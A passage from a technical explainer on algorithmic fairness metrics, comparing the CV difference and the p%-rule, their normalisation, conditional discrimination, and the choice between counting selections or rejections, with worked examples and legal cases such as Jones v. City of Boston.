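For the company, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.024. Multiplying this by 1,000 applicants gives the 24 places. If G marked group B instead, the covariance would be −0.024, so the identity uses the signed difference, which is the marked group's rate minus the other group's.

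If both groups have members, the covariance is zero exactly when the selection rates are equal. Two binary variables are independent if their covariance is zero. A score of zero therefore meets Calders and Verwer's requirement, as the 2017 paper notes. This isn't true when there are more than two outcomes. A bank might approve loans for two groups at equal rates but charge one group much higher interest.

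Because of the factor π(1 − π), the same covariance can correspond to very different gaps. A covariance of 0.01 corresponds to a CV difference of 4 points if the groups are the same size, but 21 points if one group is 5% of the population. A fixed limit on the covariance therefore allows a larger CV difference when one group is small.

*Fairness Constraints* limits a related covariance, between group membership and a person's distance from the decision boundary that separates those the classifier accepts from those it rejects. The identity doesn't apply to this covariance because distance isn't a yes-or-no outcome. Two groups can have equal selection rates even when one group's accepted members are much further from the boundary than the other's.

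A second identity concerns AUC, the "area under the curve", which is usually a measure of how well a score ranks one class of cases above another. Here it measures how often people in group A do better than people in group B. Pick one person at random from each group. AUC is the probability that the person from group A has the better outcome, plus half the probability of a tie. For yes-or-no decisions, that gives

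AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + 0.5(a − b).

In the company's case, the person from group A is selected and the person from group B rejected with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Both are selected or both rejected with probability 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54, and these cases count as ties. AUC is therefore 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55, which is 0.5 plus half the mean difference of 0.10. Žliobaitė points out this relationship and omits AUC from the survey's classification experiments because it would duplicate the mean difference. AUC is more useful for numerical outcomes such as salaries or test scores, where ties are rarer and the identity no longer holds.

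### The ceiling and the normalised difference

The CV difference can reach 1 only if every member of one group is selected and every member of the other is rejected. This is usually impossible when the number of places is fixed. If the company selected 36 of its 1,000 applicants and took all of them from group A, the selection rates would be 6% and 0%, a difference of 0.06.

Two facts determine the limit. The people selected from group A cannot outnumber all the people selected, so (1 − π)a ≤ q, and the difference cannot exceed q/(1 − π). Similarly, the people rejected from group B cannot outnumber all the people rejected, so π(1 − b) ≤ 1 − q, and the difference cannot exceed (1 − q)/π. The ceiling is the smaller of the two:

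maximum CV difference = min(q/(1 − π), (1 − q)/π).

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, proposes dividing the difference by this ceiling. This normalised difference is 0 at parity and 1 if the process selects everyone in one group before anyone in the other. The table shows three possible outcomes for the company's 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B.

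| People selected | a | b | CV difference | Ceiling | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 6 points | 0.17 |
| 360 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 60 points | 0.17 |
| 964 | 97% | 95.5% | 1.5 points | 9 points | 0.17 |

The CV difference is ten times as large in the second row as in the first, but in each row it is one-sixth of the largest difference possible for that process.

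The correction can change the conclusion of an experiment. In the half of the Adult data that Žliobaitė used for testing, 24.7% of people had high incomes, the difference between men and women was 19.9 points, and the normalised difference was 0.54. A naive Bayes classifier trained without sex as an input nearly halved the raw difference, to 10.9 points. Most of this reduction came from making fewer favourable predictions. The classifier predicted high income for only 14.4% of people, and the normalised difference barely fell, to 0.51. A logistic regression classifier that did use sex reduced the raw difference slightly, to 18.3 points, but the normalised difference rose to 0.61.

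The ceiling also helps to explain why two experiments got different results. Calders and Verwer found a difference of 34 points for naive Bayes with sex as an input, whereas Žliobaitė found 13.5 points for the same type of classifier and the same source of data. Žliobaitė's classifier made favourable predictions for only 15.4% of people. This put the ceiling at about 23 points, so the difference could not have reached 34.

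Žliobaitė's survey generally recommends the normalised difference, and accepts the raw difference when both the groups and the outcomes are fairly balanced. To support this advice, Žliobaitė generated 10,000 artificial cases in random order for each setting, then rearranged a chosen share of them so that one group ranked above the other. The normalised difference recovered the chosen share, while the raw difference could be close to zero even when discrimination was nearly total. However, this result follows from the design, because the experiment and the normalised difference's maximum both define total discrimination as one group ranking entirely above the other.

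A normalised difference of 0.17 can't be converted into a number of people without knowing the ceiling. Normalising can also make a trivial case look extreme. If the company selects a single person, from group A, the CV difference and the ceiling are both 0.17 points, so the normalised difference is 1, the worst possible value. Analysts who keep the sign must recalculate the ceiling when the gap reverses. If the one person came from group B, the signed difference would be −0.25 points, and dividing by the original ceiling would give −1.5, which is below the survey's lower limit of −1.

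### Explained and unexplained differences

Neither the raw nor the normalised difference takes account of legitimate reasons for a gap. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, divide the difference into a part that a legitimate factor explains and a part that it doesn't. They use an imaginary university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and two programmes:

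| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
| Admission rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Overall, the university admits 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a difference of 22 points. Part of the gap arises because most women apply to medicine, which is harder to enter. The size of that part depends on the rate at which each programme would have admitted applicants if it had treated men and women equally. This rate is estimated as the average of the programme's observed rates for men and women, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would have admitted 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% of the men and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of the women. The explained difference is therefore 12 points, and the other 10 points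 are unexplained.

For a factor with several values, the explained difference is the sum, over all values, of

(share of men with that value − share of women with that value) × the estimated equal-treatment rate.

The unexplained difference is whatever remains. Žliobaitė and colleagues call it "bad discrimination", which assumes that they have included every legitimate factor. If they left one out, its effect would be counted in the unexplained difference.

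The split depends on the estimated rates. With each programme's actual overall rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, the explained part would have been 15.6 points and the unexplained part only 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject those rates because they already contain the bias. Medicine's 17% is low partly because the university treats women unfairly and most applicants to medicine are women. Averaging the men's and women's rates avoids this problem, but it assumes that the bias helps men about as much as it harms women.

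The explained part can also be negative. Suppose the admission rates stay the same, but 800 men and 200 women apply to medicine, and 200 men and 800 women apply to computer science. The university now admits 31% of the women and 29% of the men, even though each programme still admits women at a rate 10 points lower. The signed difference, men's rate minus women's, is −2 points, the sum of an explained part of −12 and an unexplained part of 10. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the university slightly favoured women.

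Similarly, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973, but a comparison within departments showed a small, statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

### Who decides what is legitimate

The arithmetic works for any factor, legitimate or not. In *Griggs*, an analyst could have used high school diplomas to explain much of the gap between Black and white workers at Duke Power, but the Supreme Court held that the company had not shown that diplomas were related to the jobs. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that the data can't show which factors are legitimate, and leave that choice to the law or to experts in the field.

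In their results on the Adult data, a variable recording family relationships explains a large part of the income gap between men and women. But two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely records sex. Working hours seem a better reason for unequal pay, and the women in the data worked 36.4 hours a week on average, compared with 42.4 for the men. But someone might object that women work fewer paid hours partly because employers offer them fewer, or because they do more unpaid work at home.

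The choice of university programme raises a similar difficulty. Applicants choose where to apply, but the university decides how many places each programme has. If it gives fewer places to the subjects that women prefer, women can have a lower overall admission rate even when every programme treats its applicants equally. The method counts that gap as explained. It explicitly assumes that the historical bias consists only of direct discrimination by sex, which rules out bias in how the university allocates places.

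One could instead reject any factor correlated with sex, as the belift ratio described in Žliobaitė's survey does. Žliobaitė considers this a limitation, because any difference between the admission rates of medicine and computer science would then count as discrimination. The additive split is more flexible, but whoever chooses the factors has considerable power over the result.

Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, object that earlier methods can't separate discrimination from other influences correlated with it. They propose drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and measuring the effect of the sensitive attribute along particular paths. In the university's case, one path might run directly from sex to the decision and another through the choice of programme. The graph makes the assumptions easier to inspect,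 but someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable.

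## How the two measures convert, agree and diverge

Prule and the CV difference compare the same two selection rates, so anyone who knows one measure and the higher rate can work out the other. Since prule is b/a, the lower rate b equals a × prule. Substituting this into a − b gives

CV difference = a(1 − prule).

For the company that selected 40% of group A and 30% of group B, the CV difference is 0.40 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.10. Rearranging the identity gives prule = 1 − (CV difference)/a.

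### Why the higher rate matters

Neither measure determines the other unless the higher rate is also known. In this table, the second and third columns have the same prule, 0.75, and the last two have the same CV difference, 10 points.

| Higher rate a | b if prule is 0.75 | CV difference | b if the CV difference is 10 points | prule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 points | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 10% | 0.50 |
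| 40% | 30% | 10 points | 30% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points | 70% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 75% | 25 points | 90% | 0.90 |

A large difference limits how high the ratio can be. Because the higher rate, a, cannot exceed 1, prule cannot exceed 1 minus the difference, so a gap of 30 points means a prule of at most 0.70. But the difference can be tiny even when prule is 0.

Someone who has both measures can recover both rates, as long as the rates are unequal, which can help when a paper reports only the measures. The higher rate is the CV difference divided by (1 − prule), and the lower rate is the higher rate times prule. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group after a classifier has been trained. One classifier predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Its rates of predicted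 success for majority and minority students differed by 0.351 and had a ratio of 0.643, so it must have predicted success for about 98% of majority students and 63% of minority students.

After the adjustment, the difference was 0.030 and the ratio was 0.957. If both figures describe the same adjusted model, the rates were about 70% and 67%. The gap narrowed mainly because the model predicted success for far fewer majority students, which neither measure shows by itself.

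The calculation becomes unreliable near parity, where it divides one small number by another. If a paper reports a difference of 0.01 and a prule of 0.98, rounding alone means the higher rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

### The 80%-rule and the 0.1 cutoff

The 80%-rule requires b to be at least 0.8a, which is the same as requiring the difference to be at most 0.2a. Since a is at most 1, a process that passes the rule has a CV difference of at most 20 points. However, a process with a difference below 20 points can still fail the rule. The company's difference is 10 points, but its prule of 0.75 is below the required 0.8.

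Researchers who use the difference often want it to be below 0.1. Narla treats this figure as a research convention, not a legal standard. The 0.1 cutoff coincides with the 80%-rule when 0.2a = 0.1, that is, when the higher selection rate is 50%. The 80%-rule is stricter when that rate is below 50%, and the 0.1 cutoff is stricter when it is above 50%. The table counts a result exactly on either limit as a pass.

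| a | b | CV difference | Largest difference under the 80%-rule | prule | 0.1 cutoff | 80%-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 15 points | 18 points | 0.83 | Fail | Pass |
| 70% | 58% | 12 points | 14 points | 0.83 | Fail | Pass |
| 60% | 45% | 15 points | 12 points | 0.75 | Fail | Fail |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 10 points | 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| 40% | 34% | 6 points | 8 points | 0.85 | Pass | Pass |
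| 30% | 22% | 8 points | 6 points | 0.73 | Pass | Fail |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 1 point | 0.40 | Pass | Fail |

The two tests disagree more seriously when a process passes the 0.1 cutoff but fails the 80% rule than in the reverse case. A process that passes the 80% rule has a difference of at most 20 percentage points, but one that passes the 0.1 cutoff can have a prule of 0. For example, an employer that hires 3% of the applicants from one group and nobody from the other easily passes the 0.1 cutoff. Any employer that hires no more than 10% of either group also passes, so the cutoff is close to useless for competitive jobs.

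A lending model in Narla's experiments gave opposite results under the two cutoffs. It predicted which borrowers would default, and it flagged people in the lowest quarter of incomes 2.78 times as often as people in the highest quarter. That corresponds to a prule of 0.36. But it flagged fewer than 4% of borrowers in any quarter, so the largest difference between quarters was only 2.4 points. (Default is the unfavourable outcome here, and the next section examines how the choice of outcome affects the measures.)

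In general, if D is the largest acceptable difference and P the smallest acceptable prule, the two limits coincide at a = D/(1 − P). A limit of 0.05 on the difference coincides with the 80%-rule at a = 25%. A limit of 0.1 coincides with the 90%-rule only at a = 100%, so the 90%-rule is at least as strict as that limit at every value of a.

### Ranking many cases

The crossing point also matters when nobody has set a cutoff. An analyst who searches a large set of records for signs of discrimination may find thousands of suspicious situations and have time to check only the worst. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) examined how much the choice of measure affects which situations the analyst sees. They searched 1,000 records of German bank customers for contexts, such as loans for a new car, in which the bank approved a protected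 group less often. The protected groups were foreign workers, older people and women who were not single.

The same group was worse off under every measure in each context, but the worst contexts differed from measure to measure. Pedreschi and colleagues kept the top 1,000 contexts under each measure. The last context kept had a difference of 19.9 percentage points in the ranking by difference, and a selection-rate ratio of 0.746 in the ranking by ratio. The two cutoffs coincide when the unprotected group's approval rate is 0.199/(1 − 0.746), or 78%.

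The ranking by ratio left out a context with a difference of 24.2 points. By the identity above, the bank must have approved at least 95% of the unprotected group there, because a lower approval rate would have made the ratio low enough to be included. The ranking by difference left out a context with a ratio of 0.632, where the bank can have approved at most about 54% of the unprotected group.

These mismatches were fairly mild, since the difference and the selection-rate ratio shared more contexts than most other pairs of measures in the study. But the two measures did not rank the shared contexts consistently, so an analyst who started at the top of one list would not necessarily reach the worst cases on the other list early.

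### When the number of places is fixed

The two measures must agree if an organisation fills the same number of places from the same applicants and the same group stays disadvantaged. Let d be the CV difference, q the overall selection rate and π the disadvantaged group's population share. The two selection rates are then

a = q + πd and b = q − (1 − π)d.

Subtracting one from the other gives d, and their weighted average is q, as required. Dividing b by a gives

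prule = (q − (1 − π)d) / (q + πd).

If d rises while q and π stay the same, the numerator falls and the denominator does not, so prule falls. Both measures therefore rank any two ways of filling the places in the same order.

The table illustrates this for the company with 600 applicants from group A, 400 from group B and 360 places. From each row to the next, six places move from group A to group B.

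| Places moved | a | b | CV difference | prule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 |
| 6 | 39% | 31.5% | 7.5 points | 0.81 |
| 12 | 38% | 33% | 5 points | 0.87 |
| 18 | 37% | 34.5% | 2.5 points | 0.93 |
| 24 | 36% | 36% | 0 points | 1.00 |

With q and π fixed, a limit on one measure is equivalent to a limit on the other. Solving the formula for d gives

d = q(1 − prule) / (1 − π + π × prule).

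For this company, a prule of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of 0.36 × 0.2/(0.6 + 0.32), or about 7.8 percentage points, so it could adopt either limit and reach the same decisions. If it received more applicants next year for the same number of places, q would fall, and so would the difference that corresponds to a prule of 0.8.

The condition that the same group stays disadvantaged matters only when the groups differ in size. Suppose 800 people from a large group and 200 from a small group apply for 200 places.

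| Process | Selected from large group | Selected from small group | Selection rates | CV difference | prule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the large group | 176 | 24 | 22% and 12% | 10 points | 0.55 |
| Favours the small group | 140 | 60 | 17.5% and 30% | 12.5 points | 0.58 |

Both processes fill the same number of places, but the second has the worse difference and the better ratio. Each place changes the small group's rate four times as much as it would change the large group's. When the small group is favoured, its rate can therefore rise well above the overall 20%, and a given gap is then a smaller proportion of the higher rate. This kind of disagreement cannot arise when the groups are equal in size, because π is then one-half whichever group is disadvantaged.

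### When both rates fall or rise

A decrease in the CV score does not always correspond to an increase in the p%-rule, although *Fairness Constraints* states in an appendix that it does, by the definitions of the two measures. Suppose an employer's selection rates for two groups fall from 50% and 40% in one year to 10% and 5% in the next. The difference falls from 10 points to 5, but prule also falls, from 0.80 to 0.50. An auditor who followed only the difference would report an improvement, even though the employer had begun to fail the 80%-rule.

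Because prule is 1 − d/a, a fall in the difference raises prule only if the difference shrinks by a larger proportion than the higher rate does. In the example, the difference fell by half but the higher rate fell by four-fifths, so prule fell. If the higher rate stays the same or rises, any fall in the difference raises prule. If the higher rate falls while the lower rate holds steady or rises, the rates move closer by either measure. The remark can therefore be wrong only when both rates fall.

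That explains why the results of Zafar's group confirmed their remark. On the Adult census data, the classifiers they tested approached parity by giving the favourable prediction to fewer men and more women. In data from a bank's marketing campaign, the favoured group was customers under 25 or over 60, 34% of whom had taken out a deposit, compared with 10% of everyone else. There the classifiers approached parity only by giving the favoured group fewer favourable predictions. A third type of classifier, designed not to reject anyone in the favoured group whom the original classifier had accepted, raised both groups' rates of favourable predictions. In all these cases, prule must rise if the difference falls.

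The opposite disagreement, in which the ratio improves but the difference worsens, requires both rates to rise. Narla found something close to it in a model that predicted defaults on agricultural loans. The model initially flagged partnerships 0.65 times as often as corporations, and the largest difference between types of business was 0.9 percentage points. After an adjustment, the ratio was 1.04, almost parity, but the largest difference was 3.1 percentage points. The share of businesses flagged rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%.

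The comparison is imperfect because the ratio covers two types of business and the difference covers all of them. But dividing the lowest adjusted rate by the highest gives 16/19, or about 0.84, which is still better than the initial 0.65. The two measures would therefore very likely have moved in opposite directions if both had covered the same groups.

In the lending model described earlier, the adjustment raised the prule between the lowest and highest income quarters from 0.36 to 0.97, but reduced the difference only from 2.4 points to 1.8. Almost all of the improvement in prule came from flagging about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, twice the share who defaulted. Had the difference stayed at 2.4 points, the higher flagging rates alone would have raised prule to about 0.94. Although the ratio was much closer to equality, low-income borrowers were far more likely to be flagged than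 before.

### Scaling every rate

Multiplying every selection rate by the same number multiplies the CV difference by that number but leaves prule unchanged, because the number cancels in the ratio. For example, halving rates of 60% and 45% to 30% and 22.5% reduces the difference from 15 percentage points to 7.5, while prule stays at 0.75.

An employer could bring about this change by withdrawing half its offers at random, which would meet the 0.1 cutoff without helping anyone. A model can similarly reduce its difference by making fewer favourable predictions, which is one reason to divide the difference by its ceiling, as described in the previous section.

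Prule also has a weakness: adding the same number of points to both rates raises the ratio but leaves the difference unchanged. If the company with rates of 40% and 30% accepted another 10% of each group, its rates would be 50% and 40%. Its ratio would rise from 75% to 80%, enough to pass the 80%-rule. The 60 extra people accepted from group A and 40 from group B would benefit, but the gap between the groups' chances would still be 10 points. Anyone comparing the same organisation over time needs to know whether its overall selection rate has changed before reading much into either measure.

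### The argument from unknown scale

In *Prior Signal Editing for Graph Filter Posterior Fairness Constraints* (2021), Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues chose prule over the CV difference because of how it handles scaling. They compare selection rates of 80% and 60% with rates of 40% and 30%. The CV difference is 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second, so the first is less fair by that measure. Prule is 0.75 in both. They acknowledge that both measures reach their best values at parity, but object that the difference penalises systems for making many positive predictions.

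Their systems use graph filters, which spread scores through a network rather than make yes-or-no decisions. A filter might start from a few known members of a community on a social network and give high scores to people closely connected to them. The researchers assume that a person's score is proportional to the probability of a positive outcome, such as a recommendation to join, but they don't know the constant of proportionality.

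Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering*, write out the calculation. If Ω is the unknown constant, then

a group's rate = Ω × the group's average score.

Suppose the average scores are 0.004 and 0.003. If Ω is 100, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the CV difference is 10 percentage points. If Ω is 200, the rates are 80% and 60%, and the difference is 20 points. The scores alone therefore don't determine the CV difference. The ratio is 0.003/0.004 = 0.75 whatever Ω is, because Ω multiplies both rates and cancels.

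Some filters also divide every score by the total so that the scores sum to 1. Doubling the number of people in the network then halves the average score and tends to halve the difference between two groups' averages, even if one group's relative disadvantage stays the same. A limit on the raw difference would therefore be easier to meet in a large network than in a small one.

The argument seems decisive for scores of this kind, but it is much weaker for decisions that can be counted. An employer that selected 80% of one group and 60% of another knows both rates, so there is no hidden constant to cancel. If the disadvantaged group has 100 people, 20 more of them would have been selected at the other group's rate, compared with 10 at an employer whose rates are 40% and 30%. One can still call the two employers equally unfair because each gives the second group three-quarters of the first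 group's chance, but that is a judgement about what matters and doesn't follow from the mathematics of scaling.

### The argument from interpretation

Žliobaitė concludes the opposite and advises against using ratios at all, because they are hard to interpret and can easily mislead. Hort and colleagues repeat this advice in their survey.

One of Žliobaitė's reasons is that the survey's impact ratio is asymmetric, because it always divides the protected group's rate by the other group's. If the protected group is half as likely to be selected, the ratio is 0.5, which is 0.5 from parity. If it is twice as likely, the ratio is 2, which is 1 from parity, and the ratio has no upper limit. Averages and charts of such ratios can therefore be misleading. This is a good objection to the plain ratio but not to prule, which is 0.5 in both cases.

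The other reason is that ratios move very quickly away from parity when few people are selected. Žliobaitė points to a version of the previous section's artificial data in which 90% of people belong to the protected group and 10% of people receive the favourable outcome. If the rearranged share of cases, which represents the true amount of discrimination, is 10%, the expected selection rates are 19% for the other group and 9% for the protected group. The difference is 10 percentage points, matching the chosen share, but the ratio is 0.47. Even a share of 3% gives rates of 12.7% and 9.7% and a ratio of 0.76, which is below four-fifths.

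In Žliobaitė's view, the ratio of 0.47 indicates high discrimination where there is almost none. That follows only if the share of rearranged cases is the right measure of discrimination. Members of the protected group have a 9% chance of selection, less than half that of everyone else, so the ratio may not exaggerate their disadvantage.

### Small rates and large numbers of people

A ratio is harder to estimate reliably when selection rates are low. If one more member of a disadvantaged group of n people is selected, the CV difference falls by 1/n and prule rises by 1/(na), where a is the advantaged group's selection rate. This holds as long as the disadvantaged group's rate does not overtake a. In a group of 100, the difference changes by one percentage point whatever the value of a, but prule changes by 0.0125 if a is 80% and by 0.5 if a is 2%.

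Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed photographs of faces to eight AI models that interpret images and asked them questions about hiring, policing and healthcare. They then compared the rates of adverse answers, such as judging that the person looked sick, across groups. The last column of this table gives the higher rate divided by the lower, which is the inverse of prule.

| Model and topic | Group with lower rate | Group with higher rate | Difference | Ratio |
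|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian, 0.1% | Black, 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women, 0.3% | Men, 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Women, 0.8% | Men, 3.5% | 2.7 points | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2, healthcare | Women, 46.2% | Men, 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

These four results rank in exactly opposite order on the two measures. InternVL3 has the smallest difference and the largest ratio, and Llama 3.2 has the reverse.

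The ratio of nine is fragile, however, because its denominator, a rate of 0.1%, corresponds to a single adverse answer. The test set contained 171 photographs of Asian people, and six healthcare questions counted towards the rate, which makes 1,026 answers. One more adverse answer would have cut the ratio roughly in half, to about 4.6, but the difference would have fallen only from 0.8 to 0.7 percentage points. Khazaie and colleagues do not report confidence intervals, so readers have to check this themselves.

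A large relative disparity can also affect few people. Suppose 10,000 members of a disadvantaged group apply for a grant, and 1% of them receive it, compared with 2% of the other group. Prule is 0.5, and matching the other group's rate would take 100 more grants. Suppose another 10,000 apply for a benefit, and 81% of them receive it, compared with 90% of the other group. Prule is 0.9, but the shortfall is 900 people. A regulator that wants to reach the most people would start with the second programme, even though it passes the 80% rule.

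The first programme may still deserve attention. A scheme that gives one group half the chance of another may have a specific fault that is easy to correct. The harm also depends on what people miss out on, as well as how many miss out, and the count of 900 doesn't measure whether the benefit is worth as much as the grant.

Khazaie and colleagues report both differences and ratios, but decline to convert the average difference across their eight models into a statement of how many times as often one group receives adverse answers. The conversion requires each model's higher rate, which the average difference does not include. If one model's rates are 2% and 1% and another's are 60% and 50%, the average difference is 5.5 points. Averaging the rates first gives 31% and 25.5%, a prule of 0.82. The first model's prule is 0.5, but this can be recovered only from the separate rates.

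## Counting selections or counting rejections

A process rejects everyone it doesn't select, so an auditor can count either outcome. If the selection rates are a and b, the rejection rates are 1 − a and 1 − b, and the gap between them is

(1 − b) − (1 − a) = a − b.

The CV difference is the same whether the auditor counts passes or failures, but prule is not. If 98% of one group and 96% of another pass a test, prule is 96/98, or 0.98. The failure rates are 2% and 4%, so prule for failures is 2/4, or 0.50. The CV difference is two percentage points in both cases.

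| a | b | CV difference | prule on selections | prule on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 2 points | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The third row is the company from the earlier sections. It fails the 80%-rule on selections but would pass it on rejections.

As the previous section showed, prule is 1 − (difference ÷ higher rate). The higher selection rate is a, and the higher rejection rate is 1 − b. The difference is the same for both outcomes, so prule is lower for the outcome with the smaller of these two rates. This is the rarer outcome, which is selection if a + b is less than 1 and rejection if a + b is more than 1.

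A process that selects at least 80% of every group cannot fail the 80%-rule on selections. No group's selection rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is at least 0.8.

### Passing on both counts

Suppose a process has to satisfy the 80%-rule for selections and for rejections. Writing d for the CV difference, the two requirements are

d ≤ 0.2a and d ≤ 0.2(1 − b).

Adding the two inequalities gives 2d ≤ 0.2(1 + a − b) = 0.2(1 + d). So 1.8d ≤ 0.2, and the difference is at most 1/9, or about 11.1 percentage points. It reaches that limit only when both ratios are exactly 0.8, which makes a = 5/9 and b = 4/9.

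When applied to selections alone, the 80%-rule allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points between selection rates. Applying it to rejections as well lowers that maximum to 1/9, or about 11 points, which is close to the 0.1 cutoff that many researchers use. However, a smaller difference can still fail the rule. If the higher selection rate is 90%, the rule allows a gap of 18 points on selections but only 2.5 points on rejections.

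### Jones v. City of Boston

The choice of outcome mattered in a case about drug tests. From 1999 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair every year. Officers who tested positive for cocaine and were not cleared by a medical review or second test lost their jobs unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them former officers, sued. They denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives in types of hair common among Black people, a claim the department's experts disputed.

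The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the decision of the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, gives the results for 1999 to 2006:

| | Tests | Positive | Positive rate | Negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black officers and cadets | 4,222 | 55 | 1.30% | 98.70% |
| White officers and cadets | 10,835 | 30 | 0.28% | 99.72% |

The prule ratio is 0.21 for positive tests and 0.99 for negative ones. Black officers tested positive 4.7 times as often as white officers, but the two rates differed by only about one percentage point.

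The trial judge counted passes and ruled for the department. According to Califano and Kappelman (2012), he rejected the use of failure rates because the federal guidelines refer to selection, not exclusion. But with pass rates this high, the four-fifths rule could not have detected a disparity, because more than 20% of Black officers would have had to test positive before the ratio could fall below 0.8.

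The First Circuit reversed. It pointed out that "selection rate" is ambiguous when an employer is choosing which employees to dismiss, because it could mean the rate at which people lose their jobs or keep them. The court imagined a police department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 Black officers and nobody else. The department passes the four-fifths rule if the rule compares the shares who keep their jobs (82% of Black officers and 100% of white officers), but fails if it compares the shares who lose them (18% and 0%).

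The court found that counting dismissals also leads to absurd results, although it seems right in that example. If the department fired one Black officer and no white officers, the ratio of dismissal rates would again be 0. The court also objected that the rule can treat small benefits more strictly than mass dismissals. If 12 white officers and three Black officers received a raise, the rates would be 1% and 0.6%, and their ratio of 0.6 would fail the rule.

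The CV difference puts these examples in a more sensible order. It is 18 points for the 90 dismissals, 0.4 points for the raises and 0.2 points for the single dismissal. But the court did not adopt it either. It thought no single measure of size could determine whether a gap matters in practice, because that also depends on what happens to people. Labelling officers as drug users and firing them is more serious than putting them at a disadvantage on one part of a promotion exam.

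The court relied instead on statistical significance, the subject of the next section. The gap was far too large to be due to chance, and the court held that the plaintiffs did not also have to prove that it was large in practical terms. The department reasonably objected that with enough data, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The court acknowledged this but knew of no test for whether a gap is large enough that judges could apply predictably. It therefore refused to let a ratio above four-fifths defeat the claim, though it accepted that the four-fifths rule can still be a useful rule of thumb for agencies and employers. As the First Circuit noted when the case returned in 2016, this settled only the first of the three steps of a disparate impact claim.

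The same ambiguity can arise in hiring. The 2014 opinion mentions employers that refuse to consider anyone with a criminal conviction, and notes that another appeals court counted exclusions in such a case in 1975. The federal agencies also compared exclusion rates in the arrest-record example described earlier. According to the Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?*, the agencies' questions and answers allow this comparison when the favourable outcome is so common that nobody could fail the four-fifths rule. The guidelines therefore supported the trial judge's distinction between selection and exclusion less firmly than they appeared to.

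### Scanlan's argument

James Scanlan, a lawyer who specialises in the use of statistics in litigation, has argued since 1987 that as an adverse outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between two groups' rates of experiencing it tends to move away from 1, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to move closer to 1.

Scanlan's *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*, in Amstat News, gives the example of a test that 80% of an advantaged group and 63% of a disadvantaged group pass. If the examiner lowers the cutoff so that 95% of the advantaged group passes, about 87% of the disadvantaged group will too. The ratio of the disadvantaged group's pass rate to the advantaged group's rises from 0.79 to 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the same ratio for failure rates also rises, from 1.85 to 2.6.

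Two bell curves help to explain the pattern. In *Statistical Literacy*, Schield imagines two groups whose scores have the same spread, with group B's average half a standard deviation below group A's. A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the average. The first two rows of this table use Schield's cutoffs, and the third uses a lower one.

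| Cutoff | A passes | B passes | prule on passes | A fails | B fails | prule on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 50% | 69% | 0.72 |
| B's average | 69% | 50% | 0.72 | 31% | 50% | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation below B's average | 93% | 84% | 0.90 | 7% | 16% | 0.42 |

Lowering the cutoff from A's average to B's lets 19 more people in every 100 pass in each group. Failures fall from 50 to 31 in group A and from 69 to 50 in group B. That is a larger proportional drop for A, so the ratio of the two failure rates moves further from 1. The 19 extra passes are a larger proportional gain for B, which had 31 passes to A's 50, so the ratio of the pass rates moves closer to 1.

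The CV difference is 19 points at both of Schield's cutoffs, but only because the cutoffs are equally far from the midpoint between the two groups' averages. At the third cutoff, it is 9 points. Scanlan warns that differences also depend on how common an outcome is, so switching from ratios to differences does not avoid the problem.

### What the pattern assumes

Thomas and Hettmansperger, in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (2017), state the pattern formally. Let F_A(c) be the share of the advantaged group that scores no higher than the cutoff c, and F_D(c) the corresponding share of the disadvantaged group. Then

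failure ratio = F_D(c) / F_A(c)

success ratio = [1 − F_D(c)] / [1 − F_A(c)].

In Scanlan's pattern, both ratios rise as c falls. This takes the failure ratio further from 1, because it starts above 1, and brings the success ratio closer to 1, because it starts below.

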